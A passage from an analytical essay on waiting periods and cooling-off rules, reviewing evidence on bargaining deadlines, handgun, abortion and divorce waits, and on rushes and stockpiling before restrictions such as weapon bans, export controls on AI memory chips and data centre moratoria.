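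The pressure a deadline creates depends on what happens if nobody agrees. In most bargaining experiments both sides then get nothing, so both have a reason to give way. When a moratorium lapses, however, one side may be better off without a deal. Suppose operating without rules is worth 80 to the companies and operating under a reasonable set of rules is worth 60. If the moratorium lapses when talks fail, the companies get 80 by refusing every proposal, and the deadline puts pressure only on their critics. If it continues until there is an agreement, the companies get nothing in the meantime, and the critics can hold out instead. Whether the moratorium lapses without an agreement may matter more to the outcome than how long it lasts.

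Cooling-off periods before strikes are closer to the laboratory game than bans that one side only has to wait out, because both sides could lose something when the period ends. Under American law, for example, the president can ask a court to halt a strike for 80 days if it would endanger national health or safety. After that the workers may strike again, in which case they would lose wages and the employer would lose production.

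### From one person to an organisation

The grid-counting result is probably most useful to organisations for deciding how to begin a pause. The hour's wait helped only people who already knew what they would have to choose between. A board that stops a project for a month and defines the question only at the end would be more like the group that waited uninformed. It could instead write down the options on the first day. This extrapolates from a single one-hour experiment, but it would take little effort to do.

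Cooling off may help organisations less than individuals, because groups already behave somewhat more coolly. Oechssler and colleagues cite an experiment by Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) in which groups were more willing than individuals to accept unequal offers in the ultimatum game. Committee members also want different things. Nobody lobbies participants during a laboratory wait, but a project's supporters and opponents can spend a month lobbying undecided members. The decision may then change because one side campaigned better, even if nobody thought harder about the merits.

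Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait should be, whether it works at higher stakes and whether its effect wears off with repetition. Repetition matters for a rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applies to each new frontier model, because people who know the routine may let the time pass without deliberating.

*Paternalism and Deliberation* reports a recent experiment on how people use waits when they make rules for others. In it, 2,702 Americans set limits for strangers who could open up to 25 boxes. Each box paid $20, but one hidden box wiped out all the winnings. About 690 participants could also make the stranger wait a day before deciding, and 39% did. Those who imposed the wait set limits just as strict as those who didn't. Participants generally expected a day's delay to reduce the average number of boxes opened only from about 12 to 11, which may be why they didn't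 treat it as a substitute for a limit. Only four strangers played, so the experiment measures what rule-makers expect from a wait, not its actual effect.

Reflection may also do little when people are tempted to gain at someone else's expense. Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues (2018) found that time to reflect didn't change behaviour in games where people could cheat, or where one person divided money and the other had no say. A company that wouldn't bear most of the losses from a risky project has a similar incentive, and a longer wait doesn't change that incentive.

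## Legal waiting periods for guns, abortion and divorce

Legislatures impose waiting periods on more serious decisions than those studied in the laboratory, including buying a handgun, having an abortion and ending a marriage. Experimenters could not assign these waits at random, but governments introduced them at different times, so researchers can study most of them using difference-in-differences.

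### Handgun waits and homicide

In the United States, handgun waiting periods typically require two to seven days between buying a gun and taking it home. Some states have no waiting period but require a permit, which takes time to process. Many researchers count both as purchase delays.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared states from 1970 to 2014. They found that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state, while homicides by other means did not change significantly. The data are consistent with a fall in gun homicides of anywhere between about 5% and 28%.

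States choose when to adopt a wait and may do so as part of a wider response to crime. Luca and colleagues therefore also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994. It required background checks on handguns bought from licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to allow time for the check. Some states already had waits, and others could check buyers instantly, so the Act created a new wait in only 19 states. Congress imposed these waits, so a state's own crime problem was less likely to explain why it got one. The federal wait ended in November 1998, when a national instant check replaced it.

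The estimate for 1990 to 1998 is again 17%, but it depends on the adjustments. Without controls for factors such as background checks, poverty and age, the fall is about 10% and could easily be due to chance. The 19 states got background checks along with the wait, so researchers had to separate the two effects statistically, partly by using data from states that got only the checks. When Luca and colleagues gave small states the same weight as large ones in their longer study, the estimated effect shrank.

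Ludwig and Cook (2000) had already examined the same law in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* and found no clear effect on violent crime. Luca and colleagues reply that this study misclassified some states, and they code 16 states differently. But *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) also found no significant change in homicide. It used changes in state law, which ran from 1990 to 2013 according to UAB, the researchers' university.

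Delaying access to a new handgun by a few days could hardly reduce gun homicides by 17% on its own. At least 17% of gun homicides would have to involve a handgun bought within the previous few days, but American police usually trace guns used in crimes to sales made years earlier. The effect could be larger if some people who have to wait never buy the gun at all.

There is some evidence that this happens. Handgun sales surged nationwide after the presidential election of November 2012 and the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting a month later, partly because people feared stricter laws. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) compared states with and without purchase delays over six months. Sales, measured by background checks, were 14% lower in the states with delays than the usual gap between the two groups would predict. Google searches gave no sign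 that interest in guns had fallen there. Most of the delays lasted days or weeks, so a postponed purchase would usually still have happened within the six months. Many of the missing buyers had apparently dropped the idea, at least for the time being.

Homicide rates in the states with delays were also 3% lower over those months, entirely because of fewer gun homicides. Koenig and Schindler estimate that delays in every state would have saved about 280 lives in the half-year. Among women, most of the additional victims in states without delays died at home after an argument. The 3% isn't directly comparable with the 17%, because it measures only what changed during the surge, not any effect that delays have in ordinary times. This design has an advantage over the others, because the laws were already in place when demand jumped and their timing can't have been a reaction to the violence.

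### Firearm suicides

A few days' wait should do more to prevent suicide, because suicidal crises are often short. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) cites research which found that periods of intense suicidal thinking last only a few hours on average. Postponement is also easier to rule out here than with payday loans, because the studies count deaths by year and a death delayed by a week would nearly always appear in the same annual total.

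Five studies give the following estimates, including Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, and Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*

| Study | Years covered | Change in firearm suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | −7% to −11%, or −1% to −4% after allowing for each state's own trend |
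| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | −2% to −5% |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1987–2019 | −3.3% |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | about −5% |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | −12% after adoption, +4.5% after repeal |

The estimates differ partly because studies use different statistical methods. When states adopt a law in different years, the traditional regression sometimes uses an early adopter as the comparison for a later one. If the law's effect in the early state is still changing, this can bias the estimate. Donohue and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each state that changed its law only with states that had not changed theirs. When they ran the traditional regression on nearly the same data, it gave a fall of 7.0% instead of 3.3%. Some of the larger estimates from before 2020 may therefore be roughly double what they should be.

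The fall was largest among people aged 21 to 34, at 6.1%. It was under 3% and not statistically significant among those aged 35 to 54 and among older people. Donohue and colleagues conclude that suicide is more impulsive among young adults. But the gap between the age groups is only three or four percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of about two points. A second analysis, which estimated the effect separately for every age from 21 to 85, is more persuasive. It shows a fall of about 9% among the youngest adults, which shrinks steadily to zero by about age 75.

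Gun-rights groups object that a wait cannot cool off someone who already has a gun at home. Two-thirds of gun owners have more than one, according to NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. This is a good reason to expect a small effect, since mostly first-time buyers would benefit, but it doesn't show that there is none. Gun ownership might also explain the age pattern, because young people might own fewer guns. Donohue and colleagues found that the delays still reduced suicides after accounting for household gun ownership, but they could no longer measure the differences between age groups precisely.

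A waiting period would prevent few suicides if people who couldn't get a gun used another method. Arnold and Priestley put the fall in all suicides at about 2%. Guns account for somewhat more than half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in firearm suicides would reduce the total by 2.5% to 3% if nobody switched methods. The estimates are too rough to show how many people switched, but they suggest that most did not. Edwards and colleagues also found no significant rise in non-firearm suicides. The main contrary evidence is an estimate in the supplement to Luca and colleagues that allows for state trends. It shows non-firearm suicides rising by about 5%, enough to cancel the fall in firearm suicides.

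### Checking the 12% estimate

The newest and largest estimate comes from Hadah and colleagues, who used six decades of county death records to compare ten states that adopted a wait with 13 that never did. Firearm suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000 people, or 12%. The reported fall is 14.4 per 100,000 for white people and 25 per 100,000 for people aged 55 and over.

These figures don't fit together. The fall in the whole population has to be the average of the falls in its parts:

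overall fall = (group's share × fall in the group) + (everyone else's share × fall among everyone else)

White people made up at least three-quarters of the US population throughout the period, so a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among them would by itself lower the overall rate by 10.8 (0.75 × 14.4). That is almost 12 times the reported overall fall of 0.92 and more than the average firearm suicide rate in the data, 8.45. People aged 55 and over were about a fifth of the population for most of the period, so their reported fall of 25 would lower the overall rate by another 5 if none of them were white. A fall of 25 also equals that age group's entire average rate, 24.99. The reported fall of 1.5 among men is plausible, because men are half the population and their fall would account for 0.75 of the overall 0.92.

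Small counties are the likely cause. In a county with 200 older residents, a single death produces a rate of 500 per 100,000, and the method gives that county the same weight as Los Angeles. Rates for older people vary widely in these data, with a standard deviation of 221 around an average of 25. Because the estimate for older people isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Hadah and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of both subgroup effects, it is safest to ignore both.

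The results for repeal also raise doubts about the overall estimate. When eight states dropped their waits, firearm suicides rose by 4.5%, as one would expect if the waits had been saving lives. But suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Making guns easier to buy doesn't explain that increase, since if anything it would have led some people to switch to guns. Something else was probably pushing up suicides in those states. Firearm suicides rose much less than suicides by other methods, and among people aged 55 and over they fell by 5.1%.

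Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that states may have adopted waits along with other gun laws or spending on mental health, which would also have reduced suicides. They say the estimate from repeals, which is smaller, is closer to earlier research, and that the estimate from adoptions may partly reflect these other changes. The result also depends on the estimator. In a draft with the same title, Hadah and Compta (2025) used a different one and found an overall fall of only 0.47 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant.

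The claim that waits prevent about 3,000 deaths a year also needs correcting. Applying a fall of 0.92 per 100,000 to all 330 million or so Americans gives roughly that figure, but most Americans live in states without a wait. The figure is closer to an estimate of how many deaths a wait in every state would prevent, compared with no waits anywhere. On the same basis, a fall of 3% to 5% from the 2024 rate of 7.9 per 100,000 would prevent roughly 800 to 1,300 deaths a year.

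### Longer waits and nearby borders

Hadah and colleagues argue that longer gun waiting periods save more lives. In their data, each extra day is associated with 0.063 fewer firearm suicides per 100,000 people, a fall of 0.74%. If a suicidal crisis lasts hours, however, most of the benefit should come from the first day or two.

This doesn't establish that the later days help. The calculation fits a straight line through states with no wait and states with waits of various lengths. Because states with any wait had fewer suicides than states with none, the line would slope downwards even if only the first day had an effect. To test whether the later days matter, researchers would need to compare, say, three-day waits with seven-day waits and leave out the states without one. The slope is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it comes from the traditional kind of regression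 that Donohue's group found to exaggerate. The subgroup slopes are again implausibly large. For people aged 55 and over, the estimate is 5.63 fewer deaths per 100,000 for each day of waiting, so a five-day wait would reduce deaths by more than the group's average rate.

There is better evidence that buyers cross state borders to avoid the wait. Arnold and Priestley found no statistically significant fall in suicides in counties within 50 miles of a state without a wait, and the overall fall came from counties farther away. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary by a social science data archive, concludes that regional or national rules would work better because fewer people would live near a state without a wait.

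It is less clear how the leakage happens. As Koenig and Schindler point out, Americans have to buy handguns in the state where they live, so someone in a crisis can't legally buy a pistol at a shop across the border. They might buy a rifle or shotgun there, or get a handgun through a friend or an illegal private sale. Border counties may also differ in other ways. Still, it makes sense that the effect would weaken where an alternative is an hour's drive away, since the crisis lasts longer than the drive.

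The research organisation RAND has reviewed this literature for a decade. It counts only studies that go beyond correlation, for example by following suicide rates as some states adopt waits and others do not (The Trace, 2020). That standard would exclude a comparison like the one in *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent Firearm Suicides* (Psychiatric News), which reports 13% lower firearm suicide rates in states with waits but cannot establish a cause. RAND (2026) published the fifth and last planned edition of its review in January. It finds "moderate" evidence that waits reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, but only "limited" evidence for total suicides and firearm homicides, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). These ratings grade the strength of the evidence, not the size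 of the effect, so total homicides can rate higher than firearm homicides even though a handgun wait should reduce the total only by reducing killings with guns.

The edition covers research published up to the end of 2024, so it leaves out the two newest studies in the table. Those studies give little reason to change the rating for firearm suicides. A fall of about 3% to 5% fits most of the evidence, but even that estimate is uncertain. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) found in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* that the estimated effects of individual gun laws were generally small and imprecise.

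### Waits before an abortion

Many American states have required women to wait, usually 24 to 72 hours, between counselling and an abortion. Supporters want women to have time to reflect on a decision they can't reverse. Opponents say that most have already reflected and that the law mainly makes abortion harder to get. The two sides make different predictions about who is affected and why, and researchers can test these even though people who disagree about abortion will also disagree about whether fewer abortions would be good.

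Some states with abortion waiting periods let women receive the required information by telephone, post or internet, so they travel to the clinic only once. Others require counselling in person, which means two trips or a night away. For a woman who lives 100 miles from the clinic, a second trip increases the driving from 200 miles to 400.

Mississippi introduced a 24-hour wait for an abortion, with in-person counselling, in August 1992. Joyce, Henshaw and Skatrud (1997), in *The Impact of Mississippi's Mandatory Delay Law on Abortions and Births*, found that the abortion rate among residents then fell by more than a tenth. More women went to other states for abortions, and more had abortions later in pregnancy.

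Joyce and Kaestner (2000), in *The Impact of Mississippi's Mandatory Delay Law on the Timing of Abortion*, tested whether the law led to later abortions. They compared women whose nearest clinic was in Mississippi with women whose nearest clinic was in another state, where the law did not apply. The share of abortions after 12 weeks rose from 7.5% to 11.5% in the first group but barely changed in the second. A general trend towards later abortions would have affected both groups.

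Tennessee's 48-hour waiting period, introduced in 2015, had a similar effect on timing. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, estimate that it raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 50% to 70%. Their evidence that the total number of abortions fell is less conclusive. They calculate that the law could cost some women more than $900 in travel, lost time and higher prices for later procedures.

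A two-day delay can become much longer. A clinic may have a doctor only on certain days, and a patient has to arrange time off work and childcare twice. For someone near the end of the first trimester, missing one appointment may mean a different procedure or a more distant clinic.

Myers (2021), in *Cooling Off or Burdened?*, compared abortion waiting-period laws across the United States. Where women had to make two trips, abortions among residents fell by about 9%, second-trimester abortions rose by about 19%, and births rose by 1.5%. The country had roughly one abortion for every five births, so if the 9% drop in abortions had translated entirely into births, births would have risen by about 1.8%. The actual rise was close enough to that figure to suggest that the laws prevented most of these abortions rather than moving them out of state or out of the records.

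That doesn't show whether the women changed their minds or couldn't make the second trip. Myers found little effect from waits that required only one trip. Those waits also give women time to think, so if reflection caused the fall, they should have reduced abortions too. This suggests that travel explains most of the fall, although states that require two trips may differ in other ways, and talking to someone in person may be more persuasive than reading a leaflet.

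Interviews with women in Utah support the same conclusion. The state required a 72-hour wait between an information visit and an abortion. In *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts and colleagues (2016) surveyed 500 women at that visit and reached 309 of them three weeks later. Of those, 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. Most of the rest had miscarried, found that they weren't pregnant or were still seeking an abortion. On average, women had the abortion eight days after the visit, longer than the required three.

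Most of the women were sure of their decision at the first visit, and changes of mind were concentrated among those who had arrived undecided. The 8% therefore estimates how many women stopped seeking an abortion after the visit. The wait may have caused only some of those changes, since a few undecided women would have decided against an abortion without any law. But the 8% may also be too low, because the researchers lost touch with 38% of the women, and those who had changed their minds may have been harder to reach.

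### Cooling off before a divorce

A divorce wait usually applies to couples who have agreed to separate. In South Korea such couples could once divorce almost immediately. Family courts began trying out short waits in 2005, and since June 2008 a national law has required three months for couples with young children and one month for most others. Lee (2013), in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-Off Period on Divorce*, used the different times at which courts adopted waits to measure their effect, and found that they reduced divorces. But once the national law took effect, no courts without a wait remained for comparison, so it is hard to know how many of the couples who stayed married because of a wait divorced years later.

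On 1 January 2021, China introduced a 30-day wait for couples who register a divorce by mutual consent at a government office. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the wait. Both must then return in person within another 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. The wait doesn't apply to divorces through the courts. The following figures from China's Ministry of Civil Affairs give the number of divorces in millions.

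| Year | Registered by consent | Granted by courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 4.70 |
| 2020 | 3.74 | 0.60 | 4.34 |
| 2021 | 2.14 | 0.70 | 2.84 |
| 2022 | 2.10 | 0.78 | 2.88 |
| 2023 | 2.59 | 1.01 | 3.61 |

Newspapers reported that registered divorces fell 72%, from 1.06 million in the last quarter of 2020 to 0.30 million in the first quarter of 2021. That comparison exaggerates the rule's effect. Some couples hurried to divorce before the rule began, which raised the 2020 figure. And nobody who applied in January could finish before the end of the month, so the rule prevented any divorces from being registered for about a third of the 2021 quarter.

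If the rule had only delayed each divorce by a month, registrations would have recovered by the spring of 2021, but annual registrations remained more than 40% below the 2020 level for two years. Some couples went to court instead. Between 2020 and 2023, court divorces rose by 0.41 million while registered divorces fell by 1.14 million, so a shift to the courts could account for at most about a third of the fall.

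The rule doesn't explain all of the remaining decline in divorces. Marriages in China had dropped from about 13.5 million in 2013 to 8.1 million in 2020, leaving fewer recently married couples who might divorce. The pandemic closed offices and disrupted travel, particularly in 2022, and the partial recovery in 2023 may have been a backlog clearing. Every Chinese province has the rule, so none can serve as a comparison. The wait probably prevented a substantial number of divorces or postponed them for years, but the national totals don't show how many.

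The divorce statistics also don't measure how many couples reconciled. Both spouses have to come back to complete the divorce, so either can stop it by staying at home. The other must then stay married or go to court, where judges often refuse a first request. The statistics therefore don't distinguish a couple who regret an argument from a wife whose husband won't let her leave.

### Impulse, cost and alternatives

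The case for a waiting period is clearest for guns, even though hardly any buyers are acting on a dangerous impulse. Americans buy around ten million handguns a year, so if a national wait prevented about 1,000 suicides a year, it would save one life for every 10,000 purchases. Hadah and colleagues value each prevented death at $13.7 million, a standard government figure. The wait would then be worthwhile if it cost the average buyer less than about $1,370.

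Most buyers lose only a few days and perhaps make a second trip to the shop. Someone who needs a gun for protection from a violent former partner may lose much more. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found far weaker evidence about defensive gun use than about deaths. But if waits often left people defenceless against murder, total homicides should rise, and none of the studies here found that they did.

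With abortion, more people may change their minds, up to 8% in Utah, but many of them were undecided before the wait began. The others had mostly made a firm decision and still bore the burden of the delay. A second visit is a nuisance for a woman who lives near the clinic and has paid leave, but it may be impossible for one who lives far away and has no paid leave. Whether a two-trip rule prevents an abortion therefore depends partly on distance and money, which have little to do with how carefully the woman has thought. States that want only to give women time for reflection can let the waiting period begin with a telephone call instead of a visit.

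A passing impulse is probably more common in divorce, since a couple could once go from a quarrel to a certificate within a day. A month is also short compared with most marriages, and spouses who want to live apart can usually do so while they wait. But the month can be dangerous for someone trying to leave an abusive marriage, and because both spouses must return, the abuser can block the divorce by staying away. The only alternative under China's law is to go to court, so it matters how quickly courts grant a divorce to someone who can show abuse.

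## Stockpiling and rushing around a restriction

People can avoid a restriction by acting early when it starts for everyone on the same date and they see that date coming. Chinese couples hurried to divorce in late 2020, before the 30-day wait applied to them. Gun buyers, landowners and technology companies have rushed in similar ways. Hurrying does not help anyone avoid a handgun waiting period that is already in force, because the wait begins only when they buy the gun.

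### How a rush builds

A rush usually begins with a warning, such as a legislative debate or a news report that a rule is coming. People who expect to want the good later then weigh the drawbacks of buying it now against the risk of not getting it at all. Buying early ties up money and storage space, but many will do it if the good keeps well and the restriction looks likely. Sellers notice the extra demand and raise prices or produce more. Speculators may also buy, hoping to resell at a profit once the supply stops. When the restriction starts, people use what they have stored.

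For a good that people use at a steady rate, the size of the stockpile depends on the length of the notice and how fast they can buy:

months of supply stored = months of notice × (fastest rate of buying / normal rate of use − 1)

Say a factory uses 100 parts a month and can buy at most 150. With four months' notice, it can store two months' supply, so a six-month ban on buying parts would stop production for only four months. With a year's notice, it could store enough to keep producing through the whole ban. But if its suppliers could deliver only 110 parts a month, it could store only about 12 days' supply in four months.

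There is also a limit to how far people can bring forward things they do only occasionally, such as replacing a car. Someone who planned to buy a car five months into a pause would have to buy it at least five months early to avoid the pause, and may not have the money by then.

Exemptions make rushing more attractive. Most restrictions exempt whatever already exists when they begin, because it seems unfair to seize goods that people bought legally or to halt a half-finished building. But anyone who buys or starts building before the start date gets the exemption too.

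### Assault weapons in 1994 and 2016

In September 1994 the United States began a ten-year ban on making certain semi-automatic guns, which the law called assault weapons. The ban exempted every weapon made before it took effect, so a rifle made in August could be sold throughout the ten years even though an identical one made in October was illegal.

During the debate in Congress, dealers and collectors bid up the prices of some models by 50% or more. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice as many assault weapons in 1994 as in an average year from 1989 to 1993. Production of other guns was also rising, so the fair comparison is between the banned types and guns in general. The figures after 1994 cover modified versions that manufacturers could still legally make.

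| Change in US production | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault pistols | +69% | −80% | −35% |
| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |
| Assault rifles | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |

Much of the increase in assault pistol production was part of a general boom in handguns. Assault rifle production rose nearly four times as much as production of all rifles, so the coming ban is a more likely cause of that increase. The rifle figures are approximate because they count every rifle that the relevant companies made. Multiplying the changes together puts assault pistol production in 1999–2000 at 22% of its 1990–91 level and assault rifle production at 227%. Rifle buyers evidently accepted the modified versions, and the ban interrupted assault rifle production for only a few years.

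Assault rifle prices rose 16% in 1994 and 13% in 1995, but returned to roughly their old level by 1996 because the rush had produced enough exempt rifles to satisfy demand. In *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?*, Balakrishna and Wilbur (2021) review this research and note that the accompanying ban on new large-capacity magazines had no effect on crime for several years because so many were already in circulation. If the ban had lasted only one year, it would have expired with the stockpile largely intact.

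RAND rated the evidence that sales and prices rise before assault weapon bans as "limited", and not all prices rose around the 1994 ban. Average annual prices of assault pistols hardly changed, and some less common brands of assault rifle became cheaper through the 1990s, with no jump around the ban.

A restriction can set off a rush even when it comes with almost no warning. Massachusetts had its own assault weapons ban, which manufacturers avoided by making small changes to their rifles. On 20 July 2016 the attorney general announced, with no prior public debate, that the ban also covered many of these modified rifles and that this applied to new sales immediately. Over five days, dealers sold 1,349 more assault rifles than Balakrishna and Wilbur's model predicted, an increase of 560%. Almost all the extra sales were to people who had bought guns before. Handgun and shotgun sales did not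 rise comparably.

This rush came after the restriction had officially begun. Many dealers apparently kept selling while they could because the attorney general's office had published no list of banned models and said it expected dealers to comply voluntarily. A surprise announcement prevents a rush only if officials can enforce the rule on the first day.

Over the next three weeks, sales were 211 below the predicted total, or about 70 a week. At that rate, the shortfall would take 19 weeks to offset the extra sales from the rush. Sales in 2017 were still about 65% lower than in comparable earlier periods, so the announcement probably reduced the number of rifles sold in the long run, although some dealers may have stopped recording illegal sales.

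### Trees felled before the woodpeckers arrive

Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species that lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Owners can legally cut their pines before the birds arrive, but if they let the trees grow that old, they may attract the birds and lose the right to cut them. At mid-1990s prices, a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

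Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners acted on this incentive. They followed 1,199 plots of private pine forest in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 and used the number of woodpecker colonies nearby to measure the risk of regulation. The owner of a typical 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% probability of cutting it during those years if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% probability if there were 171, as in the part of the state where woodpeckers were most common. Owners in such areas also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger on average than owners with few colonies nearby. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly sooner. For example, if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average cutting age would drop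 by three years.

The estimates are rather imprecise. Those for tree age are significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that woodpeckers could not make owners wait longer. Counting only the colonies within five miles gives no significant effect. However, Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and more likely to fell the whole stand at once.

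The restriction could not undo the damage from this rush. When people buy early, sales later fall and then return to normal, but a pine cut at 50 years old can never become a nesting tree. Lueck and Michael roughly estimate that early cutting destroyed enough habitat in the state's southern coastal plain to support 25 to 76 colonies.

A proposal alone can start a rush. When North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to press coverage that Lueck and Michael cite. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that landowners in a small North Carolina town promptly applied to clear their land after the federal wildlife agency told residents it was mapping woodpecker habitat.

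Owners respond less when they have less to lose. In 1992 the agency drafted guidelines that halved the area of old forest an owner had to keep for each colony. From 1995 it offered to impose no further restrictions on some owners if they protected the birds already on their land. In *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting from 1993 to 1997, though this could partly be because their later survey had poorer timber data. They also expected no rush in public forests, whose managers don't keep the money from logging. In the Pacific Northwest, logging on federal land fell sharply once courts began to restrict it to protect the spotted owl.

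### A car subsidy that moved purchases by months

Car sales recover quickly enough for us to see a rush reverse itself, whereas forests recover too slowly. In the summer of 2009, the US government's month-long Cash for Clunkers program offered $3,500 to $4,500 to people who traded in an old car with poor fuel economy for a more efficient new one. A subsidy about to end creates the same incentive to rush as a ban about to begin, because people who wait will miss their chance.

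Americans bought 677,842 cars through the scheme. In *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, Mian and Sufi (2012) compared cities where many people owned eligible old cars with cities where few did, to find out how many of these purchases would have happened anyway. They estimate that the scheme caused 370,000 extra purchases in July and August. Over the next ten months, people in the cities with many eligible cars bought fewer new cars than people in the other cities, which offset most of the increase.

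In an earlier draft with the same title, Mian and Sufi (2010) estimated the increase at 360,000 and found that it had almost disappeared by the end of March 2010, seven months after the scheme ended. They also repeated the calculation as if the scheme had begun in each month from January 2004 to July 2008. None of these hypothetical start dates showed as large a rise or as sharp a reversal, so ordinary fluctuations are an unlikely explanation. Their method can't detect any effect the scheme had on all cities equally.

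Hoekstra, Puller and West (2017), in *Cash for Corollas*, instead compared households just on either side of the eligibility cut-off. They found that more than half of the subsidies went to people who would have bought a car during the two-month scheme anyway, and that the rest brought their purchases forward by eight months at most. But the scheme also pushed buyers towards cheaper, more fuel-efficient cars, which they still had after the change in timing had reversed, and it reduced total spending on new cars.

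If eight months is also about the most that people will bring a car purchase forward to avoid a ban, buyers could avoid a six-month ban entirely by buying early. Under a two-year ban, only people who had planned to buy in the first eight months could do so, and the others would have to wait or go without.

### Memory chips before export controls

Companies have also stockpiled AI hardware. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips that supply data quickly to AI processors. The Jakarta Post (2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been buying more HBM from Samsung since the start of the year because they expected the United States to restrict exports to China. One of the report's three unnamed sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

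The American export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 covered advanced processors. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the government extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had had most of a year to buy HBM.

The 30% figure doesn't measure the stockpile. Measuring it would require knowing how much memory these companies normally used, and their use was probably growing with the AI boom. Some of what they stored would have become outdated, because Chinese demand was mainly for HBM2E, as Qatar Tribune noted, and newer types of HBM were already on sale. The export controls had no end date, which gave companies a reason to store as much as they could, whereas nobody would need more than six months' supply before a six-month pause.

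Limited supply would restrain a rush for memory more than it restrained the rush for rifles. Gunmakers doubled their output within a year, but only three companies make HBM in quantity, and new factories are several years from opening, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. By late 2025 memory was so scarce that Microsoft, Google and ByteDance were scrambling for supplies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). If every AI company tried to stockpile memory at once, the main results would be higher prices and less memory for phone and laptop makers. The whole industry can't build up a reserve quickly, though one country's companies can if they leave less for everyone else.

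### Applications filed before data centre moratoria

AI chips run in data centres, and nearly 500 American communities had passed a moratorium or a ban on new ones by October 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In several places, a large project entered review just before a pause. *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026) describes two that entered Seattle's permit process shortly before the city's moratorium took effect. The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026) reports that Aurora, Colorado, began reviewing a 385,000-square-foot Microsoft project hours before its council voted for a pause.

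The timing doesn't prove that the companies hurried, though it looks suspicious. A building that size takes months to plan. The cause may also run the other way, since news of a large project can prompt a council to vote for a moratorium. The evidence would be stronger if applications generally rose once councils had started discussing moratoria, and rose more than in similar towns where nobody had proposed one.

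Developers have a reason to file early. Charlotte's 150-day pause exempts projects with valid permits and completed applications (The Real Deal, *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days*, 2026). Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, passed a one-year moratorium and then exempted a project already in progress (MPR News, *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium*, 2026). Owners of existing sites may not need to hurry. The moratorium in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, lets them expand (Gellman, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, 2026).

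Most moratoria have stopped very little so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* summarises a project-by-project check by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoria, 2.3 gigawatts (11%), spread across three projects, is likely to be delayed, not counting a separate pause in Texas. The other projects are generally unaffected because the moratorium doesn't cover their site, they already have the permit they need, or they weren't going to build during the pause anyway. Some developers may have rushed to get those permits, but a pause in 2026 doesn't delay a project that wouldn't have started building until 2028.

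Electricity shortages are also holding up data centres (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). A developer who has to wait two years for a grid connection can sit out a 150-day moratorium without losing time. Statewide pauses may have more effect, since developers can't move to the next town. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium by executive order in July 2026, halting $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

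### What an AI developer could store

How much developers can rush before an AI pause depends on what the pause stops. They could prepare for a ban on buying chips relatively easily, since chips last for years, although newer ones gradually outperform them. Developers can also collect training data in advance and store it cheaply.

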